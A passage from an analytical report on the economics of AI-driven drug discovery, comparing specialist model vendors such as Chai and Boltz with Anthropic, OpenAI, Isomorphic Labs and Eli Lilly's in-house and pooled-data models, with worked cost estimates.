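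Boltz's lead investor, Bessemer Venture Partners, says that finding a confirmed hit can now cost as little as $10,000, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars by conventional methods, according to Nexithon Technologies. Even if that is typical, the saving is only a few hundred thousand dollars per target, which limits what Boltz can charge for a hit. The venture firm a16z has backed Boltz too, but it also owns part of Formation Bio, whose founder argues that the money is in trials and not in discovery, so one of these investments could pay off even if the other fails.

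Scale Venture Partners, a software investor, was more sceptical in May 2025, before any of these deals. It argued that investing in protein design companies was still mostly a bet on drugs, and that software investors who expected biotech-sized returns would probably be disappointed. It thought a pure software company could succeed in molecular modelling only by staying far ahead of free tools. It saw better prospects in predicting toxicity, because customers already pay outside laboratories for toxicity tests and want the most accurate answer at a reasonable price.

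The Next Web's *Chai Discovery raises $400M at $3.8bn* (2026) raises a different doubt about whether belief in designed drugs will survive the first clinical failures. Chai would keep its fee if a customer's drug failed, but repeated failures could make customers less willing to renew, even if the cause was the choice of target. No antibody designed with Chai's models has yet entered a clinical trial.

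Hui thinks Chai's valuation could push it into developing drugs. If fees grow too slowly to justify $3.8 billion, investors may want Chai to own a drug that could be worth billions by itself. Hui estimates that clinical development would cost $100 million to $200 million per drug, so the $600 million Chai has raised would pay for three to six drugs if it spent nothing on models. With 40 staff, Chai could probably cover its costs with fees from a few large customers. But its investors expect a much bigger company, and similar expectations helped turn earlier AI companies into drug makers.

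## Large AI developers and drug companies as rivals

Drug companies have alternatives to buying models from Chai and Boltz. They can use a large AI developer's general model, which can run many of the free design tools, or train their own model if they have enough data. Either option could hold down the price of specialist models. Anthropic, one of the large AI developers, has also started developing drugs, which at first looks like the same move Atomwise and AbCellera made in 2023.

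### Anthropic's path from tools to drugs

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025. The product connects the company's general model to software that laboratories already use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025). In *Claude for Life Sciences*, Anthropic described its aim as "building the tools to allow researchers to make new discoveries" and added that AI models should eventually make discoveries on their own. It had therefore never promised to remain only a supplier.

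In April 2026, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million in shares (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). Two of Coefficient's founders had worked on machine learning at Genentech, but Coefficient's website contained nothing about its technology, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*.

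Accounts differ on what Anthropic wanted from the eight-month-old start-up. According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), it wanted expertise in running biotech programmes, such as choosing targets and planning a set of drugs. Sally Epstein, an entrepreneur in residence at the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, says it hired the team to build biology models into Claude. Both could be true, and a better Claude would help customers as well as Anthropic's own programmes.

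Anthropic announced those programmes in the summer, when it launched Claude Science, a workbench for researchers. It planned preclinical work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, didn't say what Anthropic would do with a promising drug candidate, The Verge reported. If it licenses its candidates to drug companies, it will still be a supplier in Gans and Stern's framework, but of molecules as well as software.

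In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. Tranbarger was working on two rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy and used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. One treatment went from idea to mouse experiments in less than 18 months, with encouraging early results, according to 龙's Chinese news article *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. At average trial lengths, a Phase 2 result would then arrive in about 2034.

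Anthropic also has a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, Kauderer-Abrams confirmed in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

### What Claude does for drug companies

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six organisations as well as the company's own programmes. The table gives the main results as Anthropic reports them.

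| Partner | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate:Biomedicines | Redesign genetic instructions for a cancer cell therapy | One design was about 70% shorter, and cells made about ten times as many receptors |
| Divergence Labs | Design antibodies for food allergy | About 35,000 designs in a month, three of which removed an allergy protein from cells better than an existing drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improve drug candidates | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks, with binding more than ten times as strong in the best |
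| Enveda | Check manufacturing documents | Review time fell from more than 25 hours to less than three |
| The Column Group | Assess possible drug targets | 45 pairs of targets and diseases assessed |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Plan trials and estimate their chance of success | A first analysis from one prompt, instead of days of work |

Most of these results lack a proper comparison. BigHat, for example, already combined AI with an automated laboratory, so its own methods may have produced much of the improvement. Enveda's test is clearer because people also checked the same 1,061 pages. Claude found all 11 problems they had found and seven they had missed. That is a small sample from one company's files, but it suggests a real saving.

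Half of the tasks in the table have little to do with designing molecules. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, estimates that slow access to information and slow operations account for about 40% of the 12 years it takes to get a finished candidate approved. He said at the Claude Science launch that AI could sharply reduce both delays and shorten the process to seven or eight years, according to The Decoder. He expected AI to shorten animal tests and human trials much less.

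In the earlier example, if every stage from the chosen candidate to the Phase 2 result took 40% less time, with no change in costs or success rates, the value of a newly chosen candidate would rise from $27 million to $45 million. That $18 million gain is slightly more than the gain from raising the Phase 2 success rate from 30% to 40%, and more than twice the $7 million saved by halving the design cost. The 40% is optimistic, and faster paperwork won't make patients enrol sooner. But the developer of a general model could earn more from this work than a specialist earns from designing binders, even if its model isn't the best at chemistry.

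Buyers can also check the savings from document review within weeks. Ellis-Taitt points out that these gains don't require trial results, so large drug companies can act on them first. That makes document review easier to sell than better molecules, whose value depends on trials years away.

### OpenAI as a supplier

OpenAI has so far stayed closer to selling tools. Its Rosalind models are for life science research, and Epstein says the company is positioning itself as a supplier to existing drug developers. In October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate programmes across departments and outside partners. Orchestra builds AI agents for this work (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). OpenAI said it would combine the software with Rosalind.

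The purchase gave OpenAI a product to sell but no drug candidates. Its strategy is closer to Certara's than to Atomwise's, since both Certara and Orchestra help customers run development programmes. OpenAI could still change its strategy. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova, quoted by Ellis-Taitt, predicts that one of the large AI developers will buy a whole drug company in 2027.

### Isomorphic Labs and its partners

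Isomorphic Labs has never sold access to its models, so it didn't move from selling models to developing drugs. It signed partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024 and with Johnson & Johnson two years later. In November 2026 it added a research deal with Merck, two days after announcing its $5 billion funding round.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports encouraging preclinical results in partnered programmes and in its own cancer and immunology programmes. It will use part of the new money to prepare for clinical trials, but in mid-November its first drugs had still not entered trials.

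The round brought Isomorphic's total raised to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The $82.5 million in upfront payments Dubach counted is about 1% of that. Partnerships may have helped persuade investors that the technology was useful, but investors are paying for nearly all of the work.

With that much money, Isomorphic could test its platform in enough trials to rule out luck, which Reverie could never afford. In the earlier example, ten Phase 2 trials cost about $1 billion, including the candidates that fail on the way. At that rate, the 35 trials needed to reliably detect a true success rate of 50% would cost about $3.5 billion, and the nearly 140 needed to detect a rate of 40% would cost about $14 billion. Isomorphic could therefore afford to demonstrate a very large improvement but not a moderate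 one, and it also has to pay for its models and staff.

Its investors have not settled on one business model, since two of them, Sequoia Capital and a16z, also back companies that sell models.

### Why the motives differ from those of earlier start-ups

Unlike many start-ups in 2023, Anthropic didn't need drugs to raise its next round. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Taking one candidate from design to a failed Phase 2 trial costs $53 million in the earlier example, or 0.04% of that cash. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so not all of the cash is available for drugs, but a few preclinical programmes make almost no difference to its finances.

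Investors may still have influenced the decision. According to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic was discussing a bigger push into biology and health care to strengthen investors' confidence before the share sale. Anthropic published its update on drug development one day after its prospectus appeared. The prospectus, as quoted in Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026), lists cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease among the diseases AI might cure. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* presents medicine as part of the company's plan to show its new shareholders growth.

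Anthropic faces a weaker form of the pressure on Atomwise and CHARM, whose investors wanted specific drugs they could value. Its shareholders are mainly buying a business that sells general AI, and two treatments for rare diseases can't add much to the company's value.

Epstein argues that the large AI developers need markets like pharmaceuticals to justify their valuations. When AI replaces office work, customers won't pay more than the work used to cost. A new drug creates value that didn't exist before, and a developer with a royalty on it would earn more as sales grew.

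The argument fits Isomorphic better than it fits Anthropic's present programmes. If Anthropic sold one drug a year for $1 billion after a successful Phase 2 trial, the income would be less than 1% of the cash it already holds. To matter much to its shareholders, it would need to sell dozens of such drugs or keep a large share of their sales. Neglected diseases are also an unlikely source of that income, since other companies neglect them largely because the sales would be small.

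Anthropic says it works on drugs because treating neglected diseases fits its mission and because the work should show it how to improve its tools. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the way to find bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". Farid made a similar argument for Schrödinger's drug work. The argument is more convincing for Anthropic's small programmes than it was for Schrödinger's expensive trials, because a company can learn a lot about laboratories, contracts and regulators before it pays for a Phase 2 trial.

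Anthropic also has less need to develop a drug to prove that its technology works. AbCellera wanted credit for its molecules because investors gave little credit for its platform. Anthropic can prove that Claude is useful through the time it saves customers, without waiting until the 2030s for a trial result. A successful treatment for muscular dystrophy would be good publicity, but few customers are likely to be waiting for one before they use Claude.

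Of the three developers, only Anthropic has moved from selling tools to developing drugs, and it still sells the tools, so its move is poor evidence that selling models fails. Isomorphic's decision not to sell access to its models is better evidence for keeping a share in drugs.

### Whether general models replace specialist ones

General models still rely on specialist ones for much of the scientific calculation. Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets by running free protein design models. SandboxAQ, which sells models for simulating molecules, has made them available inside Claude so scientists can request a simulation in ordinary language. The company argues that the real obstacle is how hard the models are to use, not their quality, according to TechCrunch's *SandboxAQ brings its drug discovery models to Claude*.

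This could help a specialist that charges by use, such as Boltz, reach customers without a large sales team. But agents can easily switch between models. A chemist might stay with familiar software for years, whereas an agent could compare five models on every job and pick the cheapest one that was good enough. Specialists would then sell more predictions at lower prices.

Anthropic is also improving the free alternatives. Its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in just under four weeks, Claude made more than 30 free models run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic published the improved code. If the full gain applied to the binder experiment, a job that cost $10,000 in computing would cost about $2,500.

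Anthropic gains when customers run more free design models, because those customers also have more work for Claude. A company often benefits when the products used alongside its own become cheaper. Chai and Boltz lose because they charge for design models. So even if general models depend on specialist models as tools, specialist companies may not earn much from them.

Specialists are safest where the free models are weak and good data are scarce. Matthew Todd and Namshik Han, two drug discovery researchers, told The Verge that a lack of good public data on how chemicals behave in the body could slow progress. One interviewee told the Israeli news site CTech that the biggest limitation for Anthropic and OpenAI is access to clinical data, such as biopsies, blood tests and long-term patient records. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse its private trial data, but this alone doesn't give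 Anthropic the right to train models on the data.

Specialist companies use general models too. Axiom, which builds AI to predict drug toxicity, writes much of its code with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*. Using Claude lowers the cost of building a specialist model, both for Axiom and for anyone who wants to compete with it.

### Lilly's models and pooled data

Drug companies can put the same pressure on specialists, and Eli Lilly has gone furthest. In September 2025 it launched TuneLab, which lets selected biotech companies use models trained on Lilly's experimental data. The models predict ADMET properties of small molecules, among other things. Lilly said the data cost more than $1 billion to produce. The biotech companies contribute their own training data in return.

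Biotech companies can help train Lilly's model without handing over their results, through a method called federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A separate host combines these changes into an improved model and sends it out again. The companies' measurements improve Lilly's model, but Lilly never sees the structures of their molecules.

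Suppose Lilly has 500,000 measurements of some property and 50 biotech companies have 2,000 each. Adding their data would enlarge Lilly's dataset by only a fifth, but the new molecules may be unlike anything Lilly's chemists have made, and Lilly's model probably makes the most mistakes on such molecules. Lilly may also build good relations with companies whose drugs it later wants to license.

Lilly's TuneLab is a serious problem for anyone selling ADMET predictions, which otherwise looked like one of the better opportunities for a specialist. The theory of specialist suppliers depends on having many modest-sized customers, but small biotech companies are short of cash, and many would rather pay with data. To compete, a start-up would need clearly better predictions than those of a model built on a billion dollars' worth of experiments, or it would have to cover properties that Lilly doesn't.

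But TuneLab also gives Chai a way to reach small companies, and Lilly's large competitors are unlikely to help improve its models. Some biotech companies may also hesitate because they expect to negotiate with Lilly one day.

Large drug companies have pooled data before. From 2019 to 2022, ten of them trained shared models in a European project called MELLODDY, using a similar method to keep their compounds secret. The gains were modest overall but larger for predicting safety and what the body does to a drug. More recently, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and others agreed to train OpenFold3, a free counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on their private structures of drugs bound to proteins. A start-up can't buy such a collection. It can sell the software or expertise that makes pooling possible, but the customers would keep the resulting model.

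### When a buyer builds its own model

Lilly is also building a drug discovery laboratory in San Francisco with the chip maker Nvidia, where biologists will work with AI engineers, according to Axios. Epstein describes a plan to link automated experiments to models, so that each round of results could improve the next round of designs. The companies said they would invest up to $1 billion over five years. If Lilly paid half of the full amount, it would spend $100 million a year, twice what it reportedly pays Chai.

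A rough calculation shows when building makes sense. Suppose a company can adapt a free model for $15 million a year, as in the earlier example of specialist suppliers, and a supplier charges $2 million a year per programme for a better model that is worth an extra $1 million per programme.

| Programmes | Licence fee | In-house cost | Extra value of the licensed model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
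| 5 | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million | License |
| 10 | $20 million | $15 million | $10 million | License |
| 20 | $40 million | $15 million | $20 million | Build |

The choice between a licensed model and an in-house one changes at 15 programmes. If the licensed model were no better, the choice would change at seven or eight. A supplier could keep the largest customer by cutting its fee from $40 million to just under $35 million.

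A company should also build its own model when performance depends mostly on its private data. Outsiders can't train on those data without permission, and the company may not want to share them with a supplier that also works for its competitors. A licence is more attractive when models improve quickly, because an in-house model that takes two years to build could be out of date by the time it is finished.

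Lilly's behaviour suggests that large drug companies will use their own models and also pay specialists. It offers its own models through TuneLab, but it also pays Chai for a custom one, has a partnership with Isomorphic and buys drug candidates from Insilico.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A drug company that uses an outside model may reveal which proteins it is working on and which molecules it favors. If the supplier also develops drugs, the customer might worry that its questions will guide the supplier's research, or that the supplier will keep its best model for itself. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* says that Anthropic could become a competitor to drug makers, but that it is too early for firm conclusions.

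So far, developing their own drugs has not driven away these companies' large customers. Novo Nordisk agreed in September 2026 to use Claude Science (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*), after Anthropic had announced its own drug programmes. Schrödinger's drug work didn't drive away its largest software customers either.

Anthropic's customers have had little reason to worry, however, because Anthropic chose diseases that they mostly avoid. They may worry more if it starts designing obesity drugs, Novo Nordisk's main business. Customers can also limit what they reveal. They can use Claude for manufacturing documents but not for their most valuable molecules, or run a specialist's model on their own computers, as Bristol Myers Squibb does with Boltz.

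Chai and Boltz have no drugs, so they can promise not to compete with their customers. That promise matters most for early work on a new target, when a leak would do the most damage. Customers would probably pay slightly more for a model that comes with it than for an equally good model from a rival drug developer, but they are also willing to buy from Schrödinger and Anthropic, which suggests that they care more about whether the model works.
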